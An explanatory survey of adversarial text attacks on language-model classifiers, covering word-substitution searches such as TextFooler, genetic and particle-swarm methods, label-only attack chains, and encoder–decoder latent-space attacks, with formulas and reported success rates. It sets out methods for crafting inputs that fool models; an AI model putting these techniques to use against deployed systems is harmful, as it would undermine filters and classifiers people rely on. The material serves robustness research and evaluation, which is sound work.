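# Adversarial Text Generated with Learned Encoders: Word-Level and Sentence-Level Attacks on Language Models

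## What is adversarial text, and when does an attack count as a success?

Adversarial text is wording that an algorithm has altered or added so that a language model makes a mistake that a human reader would not. For example, a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labels the film review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Changing "Perfect" to "Spotless" makes the classifier label the review negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) use this pair in *TextAttack* to introduce a software library of such attacks.

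The altered review is an adversarial example: an input that an algorithm has changed so that a model errs although the correct answer, for a human, has stayed the same. The model under attack is the victim model. Swapping "Perfect" for "Spotless" is a word-level attack, because the algorithm chooses its changes word by word. A sentence-level attack changes a representation of the whole sentence, or paraphrases it, so that many words and the syntax can change together. From the same review it might produce "The actor gave a performance without a flaw". (This rewording only illustrates the kind of change; whether it would fool the classifier is a matter for experiment.)

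*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) distinguishes attacks that make a model misjudge a text from attacks that make it produce forbidden output, as jailbreaks do with chatbots. Most of the experiments that established the terms used below concern misjudgement. They date from 2017 to 2024 and targeted BERT and other models of that period.

### Tasks, vectors and gradients

The two recurring tasks are text classification and extractive question answering. A classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative, or spam and not spam. An extractive question-answering model receives a question and a passage and must mark the segment of the passage that answers the question. SQuAD, the standard dataset, holds 107,785 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019), which first appeared under the name AdvCodec,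 includes an example from a passage about the BBC series *Doctor Who*, in which the question is "Who ended the series in 1989?" and the answer is "Jonathan Powell". The model scores every position in the passage as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, so it chooses among positions much as a classifier chooses among classes.

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a lookup table to replace each token with an embedding, a list of numbers. The network uses the embeddings to compute one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A gradient describes how an output would change if each number it depends on increased slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its error. An attacker who has the parameters can instead compute gradients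 with respect to the input and look for changes that increase the error.

An encoder turns a text into a vector, and a decoder turns a vector back into text. Developers train the two together by encoding a sentence, decoding the result and penalising every departure from the original. The pair is called a codec, or autoencoder. The vector the encoder produces is the latent vector, and the latent space is the space of all such vectors. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) used latent vectors of 100 numbers. If training has gone well, a vector close to the one for "Perfect performance by the actor" decodes to another sentence of similar meaning, though this is not guaranteed.

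### Why the method for images fails on text

Attacks on spam filters are older than deep learning, but work on images supplied the standard method. In the best-known case, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reproduce, an image classifier recognises a panda and then labels the same picture a gibbon after the attacker has added a faint layer of noise. The Fast Gradient Sign Method computes that noise in one step:

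$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the model's error and $\nabla_x L$ the gradient of that error with respect to the pixels. The attack changes every pixel's value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the error. The result is still an image, and a viewer does not notice the difference.

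Text cannot be changed in such small steps, because no word lies one per cent of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". An attacker can add noise to the embedding of "perfect", but the new vector will almost never match the embedding of any word, so the attacker has no word to give the victim model. The size of an edit also reveals little about its effect on meaning. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) observe in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that inserting the single word "not" can negate a whole sentence. Readers can also always tell two different strings apart, so no change of wording is truly imperceptible. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that text needs its own definition of success, one that states which properties of the original must be preserved.

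### The attack as an optimisation problem

Guo and colleagues give the general statement. The attacker looks for an altered text $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \ell(x', y; h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the original text, $y$ its correct label and $h$ the victim. The function $\rho$ measures how far $x'$ has moved from $x$ in meaning, and $\varepsilon$ is now the largest movement the attacker allows. The loss $\ell$ is the victim's margin, the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival:

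$$\ell(x', y; h) = \max\left(\phi_h(x')_y - \max_{k \neq y} \phi_h(x')_k + \kappa,\; 0\right)$$

Here $\phi_h(x')_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $k$ runs over the other classes, and $\kappa$ is the margin by which the attacker wants a wrong class's logit to exceed the correct one. For the film review, a probability of 99% for "positive" means that its logit is about 4.6 higher than the logit for "negative". With $\kappa = 0$, the loss therefore starts at about 4.6 and reaches zero when the two logits are equal.

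An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model gives any wrong output. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one chosen wrong output, and its loss compares the chosen class with the highest-scoring of the others. The two forms are the same when there are only two classes, but they can differ a great deal on a five-star scale.

Many attacks replace the hard limit with a penalty and minimise $\ell + \lambda\rho$, where $\lambda$ sets the price of a change in meaning. Zhao and colleagues turn the problem round and look for the nearest latent vector whose decoded text changes the victim's decision:

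$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \; \lVert z - E(x) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(D(z)) \neq h(x)$$

$E$ maps text to a latent vector, $D$ is the decoder, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is distance. The formula uses distance in latent space instead of $\rho$, assuming that nearby vectors decode to sentences with similar meanings.

In practice, $\rho$ combines several requirements. Morris and colleagues, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, count a perturbation as successful if it achieves the attacker's goal and satisfies the constraints the situation requires. They sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?". Writing "winter's day" violates the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" violates the one on grammar. A version full of misspellings shares too few characters with the original. "Am I gonna compare thee"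 keeps the grammar and meaning but looks suspicious. Which constraints apply depends on the attacker. Someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs good grammar, whereas readers of a pirated PDF may not mind signs of tampering.

Preserving the meaning usually preserves the correct answer, but not always. If the task is to tell modern English from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The limit $\varepsilon$ matters just as much, because a success rate means little without the constraints used to measure it. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints of one word-replacement attack, TextFooler, to fit the judgement of human raters, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

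### Where the search moves and what guides it

An attacker chooses a search space and, separately, the information that guides the search. The attacker can search over different words, or over latent vectors that a decoder turns into text. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four levels of access to the victim model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and gradients, a score-based attacker receives only class probabilities, a label-only attacker receives only the final label, and a blind attacker receives nothing.

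Word-level attacks exist for every degree of access to the target model. HotFlip uses gradients to choose its swaps, TextFooler uses class probabilities, and the attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) needs only the label. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) cites the word substitutions that Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała used against author-profiling models in 2021 as an example of a blind attack.

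The same four levels apply to latent vectors. T3 follows gradients from the victim back through the decoder, so a codec attack can also be a gradient attack. Moraffah and Liu's attack, S2B2, uses class probabilities to guide its search through latent space. Zhao and colleagues sample around the original vector and check only whether the label has changed. An attacker can also decode a nearby vector and submit the result without searching, as Moraffah and Liu did for comparison.

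| Guidance from the victim | Search over words | Search over latent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients (white-box) | HotFlip | T3 |
| Class probabilities (score-based) | TextFooler | S2B2 |
| Final label (label-only) | *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* | Zhao and colleagues |
| Nothing (blind) | Substitutions against author profiling | Decoding without search, in Moraffah and Liu |

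Moraffah and Liu's comparison shows that the type of guidance and the source of candidates separately affect the success rate. They attacked BERT on AG News, a dataset of news items sorted by topic, and kept the latent space fixed while they varied the guidance. The attack succeeded on 69.1% of inputs with no feedback and on 75.4% with only labels. Using probabilities to pick among finished candidates gave 77.3%, and using them to steer the search gave 81.2%. When they kept label-only guidance but took candidates from a paraphrase generator instead of the latent space, the rate fell from 75.4% to 68.1%. The comparison supposedly left out any penalty for changes in meaning, yet the 81.2% success rate and its similarity score are identical to those of the full attack, which includes the penalty.

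A blind attacker learns nothing from the victim model but can still use gradients from another model. Q-FAKER, for example, never queries its victim. It trains a surrogate, a substitute model for the same task, on different data, and uses the surrogate's gradients to shift the internal states of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. GPT-2 keeps the first half of the original text and writes a new continuation. Na and colleagues report that, with one attempt per input, the attack succeeded on 54.6% of inputs in a dataset of sensitive information and 0.7% in a spam dataset.

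Q-FAKER is also a transfer attack, since it crafts text against one model and uses it against another. Some transfer attacks need to see the target model's predicted labels. For example, Guo and colleagues crafted text against GPT-2 and submitted samples to BERT until one changed BERT's label. On AG News, this lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 8.8%.

The attacker separately chooses whether to edit the original text or add to it. An in-place attack edits the text, for example by changing "Perfect" to "Spotless". A concatenation attack adds a sentence before or after the original, which stays intact and so keeps its meaning. The constraint is instead that the added sentence must not change the correct answer. In question answering, that sentence might describe a different person ending a different programme in a different year.

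### Counting successes

*Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) groups the usual measures of an attack into three categories, which are the victim model's loss of accuracy, the quality of the altered text and the efficiency of the attack algorithm.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. Studies differ on which inputs they count. Moraffah and Liu count only texts that the victim classified correctly beforehand. Accuracy under attack is the victim's accuracy once the successful alterations have replaced the originals. Under Moraffah and Liu's definition, it equals $A(1-s)$, where $A$ is the original accuracy and $s$ is the success rate. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, the word-level method BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 10.6%, which implies a success rate of about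 89%.

Other definitions are looser. For five-star restaurant and shop reviews, Wang and colleagues define untargeted success as the share of examples that end with a label other than the true one. When they allowed TextFooler to edit only a sentence placed before the review, BERT gave the attacker's chosen rating in 4.2% of cases and some wrong rating in 31.8%. But BERT was wrong on 29.7% of reviews before any attack, and if the 31.8% includes those errors, they account for nearly all of TextFooler's untargeted success.

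Question answering has its own scores, exact match (EM) and F1. EM is the share of answers identical to the reference. F1 measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of words in the given answer that are in the reference) and recall (the share of words in the reference that are in the given answer). If the reference is "Jonathan Powell" and the model answers "Powell", EM is 0, precision is 1, recall is one half and F1 is about 0.67. An untargeted attacker wants both scores low. For targeted attacks, researchers compute the scores against the attacker's chosen wrong answer, so high values mean success.

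The simplest measure of quality is the perturbation rate, the share of words changed; the label-only word attack discarded examples above 25%. A semantic similarity score estimates how much meaning two texts share, often as the cosine of the angle between their sentence embeddings. BERTScore matches each token of the original to the most similar token in the altered text and averages the similarities, giving rare words more weight. Moraffah and Liu use BERTScore inside their attack but report results with a different measure, based on the Universal Sentence Encoder, so that the attack is not evaluated on the score it optimised. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model such as GPT-2 predicts a text, and lower values usually indicate more fluent wording. Researchers dispute whether these measures agree with human judgement.

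Efficiency is mostly measured in queries, the number of times an attacker submits a text to the victim model. S2B2 needs up to 1,000 per input, and one score-based word attack averaged more than 2,000, according to Zang and colleagues. The number of queries allowed can determine whether an attack succeeds. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 93.0% to 13.6%, using an average of 1,134 queries per review. Na and colleagues tested TextFooler on other datasets with a limit of ten queries, and it never succeeded on two collections of spam and two of sensitive information.

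## How do search-based attacks choose which words to replace?

A search-based attack repeatedly changes some words, submits the result to the victim model and uses the output to decide what to change next. Morris and colleagues, who built the TextAttack library, divide every such attack into four parts. A transformation supplies candidate replacements, such as a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Constraints reject candidates that damage the meaning or the grammar. A goal function checks whether the victim's output counts as a success and scores how close a failed attempt came. A search procedure decides which candidates to submit and in what order. Attacks often share parts. TextFooler, for example, draws its candidates from the same embedding space as an earlier genetic attack and uses the same search procedure as BERT-Attack.

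The search procedure matters because no attacker can try every combination. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, count the altered versions of a text with $W$ words and $T$ possible substitutes for each word:

$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

If each word in a 20-word text can stay as it is or be replaced with one of $T = 50$ substitutes, there are $51^{20} - 1$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{34}$, altered versions of the text. A greedy search chooses one word at a time and never changes it afterwards, so it needs only about 1,000 queries: one for the original text, 20 to find out which words matter, and at most $20 \times 50 = 1{,}000$ to try substitutes. However, it may miss a combination that would have worked.

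### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker who sees the victim's class probabilities. The attack first deletes each word in turn and queries the victim again. The importance of word $w_i$ in a text $X$ with correct label $Y$ is the resulting fall in probability:

$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

$F_Y$ is the probability the victim model assigns to label $Y$, and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without the word $w_i$. If deleting the word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance score. It then sorts the words by importance and drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

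For the most important word, TextFooler collects up to 50 neighbours whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original word's. Ordinary embeddings can place antonyms such as "good" and "bad" close together because they occur in similar contexts. TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted embeddings, which Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted in 2016 to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart.

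The attack then keeps only neighbours with the same part of speech as the original word. It puts each remaining neighbour into the text, encodes the old and new versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and rejects the neighbour if the two versions are less similar than a set threshold. Jin and colleagues say that this check compares the new text with the original, but their pseudocode compares the new text with the text as altered by earlier replacements, which would let small shifts in meaning accumulate.

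TextFooler tests the remaining substitutes on the victim model. If any change the predicted label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "A charming film with a clever plot" a 0.95 probability of being positive.

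| Step | Text submitted | Probability of "positive" (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A charming film with a clever plot | 0.95 |
| Delete "charming" | A film with a clever plot | 0.70 |
| Delete "clever" | A charming film with a plot | 0.78 |
| Delete "plot" | A charming film with a clever | 0.92 |
| Delete "film" | A charming with a clever plot | 0.94 |
| Replace "charming" | A delightful film with a clever plot | 0.96 |
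| | An enchanting film with a clever plot | 0.90 |
| | A quaint film with a clever plot | 0.62 |
| Replace "clever" | A quaint film with a smart plot | 0.66 |
| | A quaint film with a cunning plot | 0.41 |
| | A quaint film with a crafty plot | 0.38 |

"Charming" has an importance of 0.25 and "clever" 0.17, so the attack starts with "charming". Among its neighbours, "charm" fails the part-of-speech filter and "seductive" fails the similarity filter. None of the three remaining neighbours brings the probability below 0.5, so TextFooler keeps "quaint" and moves on to "clever". Both "cunning" and "crafty" now change the label. If "cunning" keeps the sentence closer to the original, TextFooler returns "A quaint film with a cunning plot", even though "crafty" lowers the probability further. The attack has used 14 queries: one for the original, seven for deletions (the table omits the three stop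 words) and six for substitutes. It never tests whether "delightful" would have worked with "cunning", which would have preserved more of the praise.

Real attacks also tend to stop well before the worst case. On MR, a dataset of film reviews that average 20 words, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries on average, about a sixth of the 1,021 calculated above. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to text length. News articles averaging 885 words took 4,403 queries each, and BERT's accuracy at telling real articles from fake ones fell from 97.8% to 19.3%. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to do the reverse.

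Removing parts of the attack shows what each contributes. When the attack replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on MR was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. Removing the similarity filter lowered accuracy to 6.2% but made the substitutes worse. In one review, the full attack changed "melrose place" to "melrose spot", while the unfiltered attack produced "melrose mise".

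Some bad replacements still pass the filters. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" by replacing "shows" with "testify", a synonym for a different sense of the verb. Other replacements are harmless in one task but not in another. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would hardly affect the sentiment of a review, but if a premise says that a kid is running, it doesn't follow that a girl is running.

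The altered texts also mostly fail to fool models other than the one they were made to attack. Jin and colleagues tested altered IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT on two older kinds of classifier, a convolutional network and an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads a text word by word). The convolutional network classified 84.1% of the reviews correctly, and the LSTM 85.1%.

### Populations of texts and other sources of words

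While a greedy search carries a single text forward, the genetic algorithm that Alzantot and colleagues introduced in 2018 works on a population of 60 altered copies. In each of up to 20 rounds, it selects pairs of copies, favouring those closest to fooling the victim, and combines the words of each pair into a new copy. It then replaces a random word in the new copy with the best available substitute. Because many copies survive from round to round, the algorithm can keep a change that is useful only together with another, such as "delightful" in the example above.

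Zang, Qi and colleagues applied particle swarm optimisation to the same problem in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2020). Each particle is an altered text that moves through the space of possible texts. In every round, the algorithm makes a new substitution in each particle and mixes in words from the best version that particle has reached and the best that any particle has reached. The attack also takes its candidate words from a different source, HowNet, a knowledge base that describes words by their sememes, or minimal units of meaning. A substitute must share the original word's sememes and part of speech.

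BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, get candidate replacements from BERT, a masked language model. The attacker hides a word, and BERT proposes words that fit the gap. Its proposals depend on the surrounding sentence, whereas a dictionary or an embedding space offers the same neighbours for a word wherever it occurs. The result is usually fluent, but the new word can mean something quite different from the original. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) gives examples in which BAE replaced "powerful" with "short" in a description of a piece of filmmaking, and "tears" with "greed".

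Such attacks therefore depend heavily on their constraints. TextAttack's settings for BAE require a sentence similarity of about 0.94 in a window around the changed word, while those for BERT-Attack require only 0.2 and allow changes to 40% of the words. Morris and colleagues measured a success rate of 16.9% for BAE against BERT on AG News. Guo and colleagues' figures for BERT-Attack on the same dataset imply about 89%. The thresholds may not explain the whole gap, since the numbers come from separate studies, but both attacks get their words from the same kind of model and work through the text in order of importance.

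The same difficulty affects most comparisons between published attacks. Morris and colleagues ran several of them against BERT on MR, with success rates of 40.7% for a faster version of the genetic attack, 61.5% for BAE, 88.7% for TextFooler and 92.7% for the particle swarm attack. The faster genetic attack can change at most 20% of the words and uses a language model to check that each substitute fits, while the particle swarm attack has no separate similarity check. Because the constraints differ, we cannot tell from these success rates which search procedure is best.

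### Search procedures under equal conditions

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded more often than the genetic attack. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, Morris and colleagues gave the two search procedures the same candidates and constraints and found that genetic search succeeded more often, so TextFooler's original advantage came from its looser constraints. With TextFooler's constraints, on 1,000 reviews from MR, genetic search fooled BERT 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's greedy search did so 91.1% of the time. With much stricter constraints, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%.

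The genetic search succeeded a few more times than the greedy search but used many more queries. Under TextFooler's constraints, it used 3,226 queries per review, compared with 77 for the greedy search. Under the strict constraints, it used 4,432, compared with 27.

Morris and colleagues then removed the strict constraints one at a time. Removing the limit on the distance between the old and new word had the largest effect, raising the success rate of the greedy search from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence-similarity check raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. The strict version required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the two words. Morris and colleagues give a threshold of 0.5 for the original TextFooler, although Jin and colleagues report 0.7.

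Yoo and colleagues ran a broader comparison of five search procedures, using them to attack BERT and an LSTM. They drew candidate substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet and WordNet, a lexical database that groups English synonyms. Two of the procedures were new to this comparison. A full greedy search tries every substitute for every word in each round, instead of ranking the words once at the start. Beam search does the same but carries several of the best texts into the next round.

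The number of texts a full greedy search submits to the model grows with the square of the original text's length. For the text of 20 words with 50 substitutes each, a search that ends up changing every word submits $50 \times (20 + 19 + \dots + 1) = 10{,}500$ texts, about ten times as many as TextFooler's search. A beam of eight texts multiplies that number by roughly eight.

The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of attacks on BERT using Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries in brackets. Yoo and colleagues averaged the queries over successful attacks only, so the average including failed attacks may be different.

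| Search procedure | Embedding neighbours | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9 (61) | 72.3 (279) | 53.9 (118) |
| Words ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7 (189) | 91.9 (364) | 54.3 (238) |
| Full greedy search | 39.5 (810) | 93.2 (3,668) | 63.2 (1,480) |
| Beam search with eight texts | 42.7 (5,546) | 95.6 (19,810) | 67.3 (9,674) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6 (5,098) | 89.3 (11,015) | 62.1 (8,257) |
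| Particle swarm | 47.2 (20,279) | 96.6 (62,346) | 74.9 (28,971) |

The source of candidate words affected the success rate more than the search procedure did. With TextFooler's ranking, taking candidates from HowNet instead of embedding neighbours raised the success rate by 58 percentage points. With the same candidate source, the best search procedure beat the worst by 17 to 24 points. Part of the 58-point gain arose because Yoo and colleagues required a minimum similarity between the old and new word only for embedding neighbours.

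Across all of Yoo and colleagues' tests, particle swarm and beam search succeeded most often. Particle swarm's average success rate was only 1.2 points higher than that of beam search with a beam of eight texts, and it needed about six times as many queries. The genetic algorithm beat this beam search in only one of 15 settings. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for a text of one or two sentences and ranking for anything longer than a few sentences, unless the number of queries doesn't matter to the attacker.

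In Jin and colleagues' test of TextFooler, replacing words in a random order instead of the ranked order made the attack far weaker. But when Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on MR with embedding neighbours, deletion ranking succeeded on 17.0% of reviews and random order on 17.6%. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words to change, while Yoo and colleagues let the search continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. A good ranking puts the decisive words early, so the attack needs fewer edits, but a random order often reaches the same words if enough edits are allowed. Random order was still clearly worse in some settings, such as with HowNet substitutes on Yelp.

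Access to gradients helped little in ranking words. In 12 of the 15 settings, ranking words by deleting them or masking them with a placeholder led to at least as many successful attacks as ranking them by gradient.

### GAversary

In 2026, Singh and colleagues proposed GAversary, another attack based on evolutionary search. It stores each altered text as a list of positions and replacement words, and begins by making five random changes to each member of the population. New members inherit each replacement from either parent with a probability of one half. To add a change, the algorithm hides a random word that is not a stop word and uses up to four words on either side to estimate an embedding for the gap. From the words nearest to that estimate, it keeps the one that moves the victim model furthest towards an error. The attack is score-based and imposes no constraint on part of speech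 or similarity.

Singh and colleagues tested GAversary on MR and AG News and compared it with BAE and with A2T, an attack that ranks words by gradient. They report accuracy under attack, from which the formula in the previous section gives approximate success rates. For BERT:

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy before and after | Implied success rate | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
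| MR, GAversary | 84.2% → 19.5% | 77% | 20.7% | 133 |
| MR, BAE | 84.2% → 36.5% | 57% | 13.7% | 63 |
| AG News, GAversary | 95.1% → 73.2% | 23% | 12.3% | 218 |
| AG News, BAE | 95.1% → 81.6% | 14% | 7.3% | 123 |

Older victims fell more easily. The accuracy of a convolutional network on MR went from 76.8% to 5.8%, at an average of 92 queries.

GAversary could search a larger set of permitted texts than BAE, which checks similarity and part of speech, so the experiment does not show that evolution is a better search procedure. Yoo and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that it is. Some of GAversary's changes also alter facts. In a news item about a space tourism bill, it replaced "Congress" with "Senate". Singh and colleagues observed that all three attacks swap proper nouns in this way, because names of cities or institutions occur in similar contexts and have similar embeddings.

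The reported query counts are hard to reconcile with the description of the algorithm. Singh and colleagues give a population of 60 in the text but 20 in their table of settings. With five initial changes per member, the attack makes 300 or 100 changes before the first round of evolution, and choosing each change from several candidates should take several queries. Yet the average query counts for the six pairs of victim and dataset are between 89 and 218. TextAttack, which they used, stores the victim's output for texts it has already submitted, and this may explain part of the difference.

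### Searching with labels alone

An attacker who sees only the predicted label cannot tell whether a failed attempt came close to changing it. In the invented example, "quaint" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.62, but the label remained "positive", as it did for "delightful". Deleting words one at a time is just as uninformative unless a single deletion changes the label.

Many label-only attacks first replace words until the label changes, even if this distorts the meaning, and then undo as many changes as they can. Suppose that a classifier labels the altered text "A quaint movie with a cunning scheme" as negative. The attacker restores the original words "film" and then "plot", and the label stays negative both times. Restoring "charming" makes the label positive again, so the attacker keeps "quaint". Each query reveals only whether the altered text still fools the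 classifier, but that is enough to remove unnecessary changes. SSPAttack follows this pattern, and HQAAttack also starts from a successful text and looks for substitutes closer in meaning to the original words.

Other label-only attacks try to rank the words by importance. LimeAttack estimates importance with a local explanation method, which fits a simple model to the victim's labels for variants of the text. TextHacker keeps a table of word importance and updates it according to which past edits changed the label. VIWHard trains a separate model to recognise vulnerable words, so finding them takes no queries to the victim.

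In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) start from the observation that these attacks succeed on different texts. Their method searches for the best order in which to run three attacks from a pool of seven, rather than searching for words itself. The three attacks share a limit of 1,000 queries per text. If one fails, or if its result changes more than 10% of the words or falls below a similarity of 0.9, the next starts again from the original text with the remaining queries.

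Chen and colleagues chose the chain once, using 100 film reviews from MR with BERT as the victim. They used a genetic algorithm to search for chains that had a high success rate and changed few words, then applied a selection rule to pick a compromise between the two aims. The chosen chain runs HQAAttack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. They applied it unchanged to other datasets and victims, with 1,000 texts in each test. The table shows success rates as percentages of the texts the victim had classified correctly, with the rates for HQAAttack alone in brackets.

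| Victim | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 52.3 (36.5) | 60.3 (58.9) | 79.8 (76.1) | 85.2 (81.4) |
| LSTM | 38.7 (28.4) | 42.5 (42.2) | 66.1 (61.7) | 89.3 (81.4) |
| DistilBERT | 44.8 (43.8) | 36.8 (32.5) | 61.2 (55.6) | 75.1 (73.9) |

Chen and colleagues also attacked the language model Qwen2.5 after fine-tuning it on each task, and succeeded in 41.2% to 64.2% of cases. They limited attacks to 1,000 queries per text but did not report the average number each attack used.

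The chain did better than HQAAttack alone in all twelve comparisons, but by less than six points in nine of them. HQAAttack runs first and accounts for most of the successes. One control experiment is hard to explain. On Yahoo questions with the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a chain of the three strongest individual attacks succeeded in 49.5% of cases, while HQAAttack alone reached 55.8% in the main experiment. That chain also begins with HQAAttack and gives it the full 1,000 queries, so adding the other attacks should not lower the rate.

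The search for a chain may also have been unnecessary. Seven attacks allow only $7 \times 6 \times 5 = 210$ ordered chains of three, although Chen and colleagues call it impractical to evaluate every chain. Their genetic algorithm ran for ten generations with a population of 30, which allows about 300 evaluations if it tests every new member. Testing all 210 chains would have required no more evaluations and would have guaranteed finding the best one on the sample.

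## How can an encoder and decoder make sentences searchable?

A word-level search gets from one text to the next by swapping words, so the texts it reaches keep most of the original syntax. With a codec, an attacker can search among vectors instead. The attack encodes the original text $x$, moves the resulting vector by some amount $\delta$, decodes the moved vector and submits the new text to the victim model $h$:

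$$z = E(x), \qquad z' = z + \delta, \qquad x' = D(z'), \qquad h(x') \neq h(x)\,?$$

If the label has not changed, the attacker tries another $\delta$. With vectors, unlike words, an attacker can sample at random within a chosen distance of the original, or average several movements and give more weight to those that worked.

Latent-space attacks differ mainly in how they choose the perturbation $\delta$. They all depend on the encoder and decoder, because the victim model receives only the decoder's output.

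### What the codec has to do well

With $\delta = 0$, the decoder should return the original text, but codecs vary widely in how accurately they do this. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) passed the 790 test queries of ReasonSeg, a dataset of questions about images, through three codecs that had not been trained on it. They compared the outputs with the originals using BLEU-4, which measures overlap in short word sequences and gives an exact copy a score of 1. SONAR, a multilingual codec with a billion parameters, scored 0.72. A graph-based variational autoencoder scored 0.22, and DeCap, which decodes vectors from the image-and-text model CLIP, scored 0.02.

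A weak codec can return a different story from the one it was given. Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, trained a BERT encoder and an LSTM decoder on AG News. Their training loss penalised errors in reproducing the text and in predicting its topic from the vector. In two examples, the reconstruction kept the topic label and almost nothing else. A "sports" report on American cyclists' medals at the Athens Olympics became one about Indian and Australian cricket, and a "world" story about sanctions against rebels in Burundi became one about Israeli troops in Gaza.

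The difference between $x$ and $D(E(x))$ is the reconstruction error. This error is one source of drift, a change in meaning that the decoder introduces. Moving the vector can add more drift.

To limit drift, the decoder must turn nearby vectors into texts with similar meanings. Zinkovich and colleagues checked this with groups of up to five paraphrases, counting how many of a sentence's paraphrases were among its nearest neighbours in latent space. SONAR separated the groups about as well as CLIP's text encoder did, but less well as sentences grew longer. They also found that one of SONAR's 768 coordinates correlates strongly with text length (−0.956), so two paraphrases of different lengths can lie far apart. Nearby vectors can also decode to texts with different meanings. When Zhao and colleagues moved the vector for "A man playing an electric guitar on stage", their decoder produced sentences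 about an acoustic guitar, an accordion and a man playing with an elephant.

Finally, a moved vector must decode to fluent text. An ordinary autoencoder learns to decode only the vectors that its encoder produces, and the points between them may decode to nonsense. A variational autoencoder reduces this problem by encoding each text as a small probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ and decoding random samples from it. Its training loss is

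$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x) \,\Vert\, p(z)\right)$$

The first term penalises the decoder for failing to reproduce $x$. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the encoder when the text's distribution differs from $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian, which draws all texts into one region. The two terms conflict because more overlap between the distributions of different texts leaves fewer gaps in the space but makes it harder to tell which text a vector came from.

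### Sampling at growing or shrinking distances

In 2017, Zhao and colleagues addressed the gaps differently, with an adversarially regularised autoencoder. Its encoder turns a sentence into a code of 300 numbers. Another network, the generator $G$, turns 100 random Gaussian numbers into such a code, while a critic learns to distinguish generated codes from those of real sentences. Training continues until the critic can barely distinguish them, so a random vector should decode to something resembling a sentence.

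The generator runs only from random numbers to codes. To attack an existing sentence, Zhao and colleagues needed the random vector that would have produced it, and they trained an inverter $I$ to estimate that vector:

$$\min_{I} \; \mathbb{E}_x \left\lVert G(I(E(x))) - E(x) \right\rVert + \mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathrm{JSD}\left(z, I(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The first term requires that a real sentence's code be recovered after it is mapped through the inverter and back. The second term requires the same for random vectors, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The search starts at $I(E(x))$.

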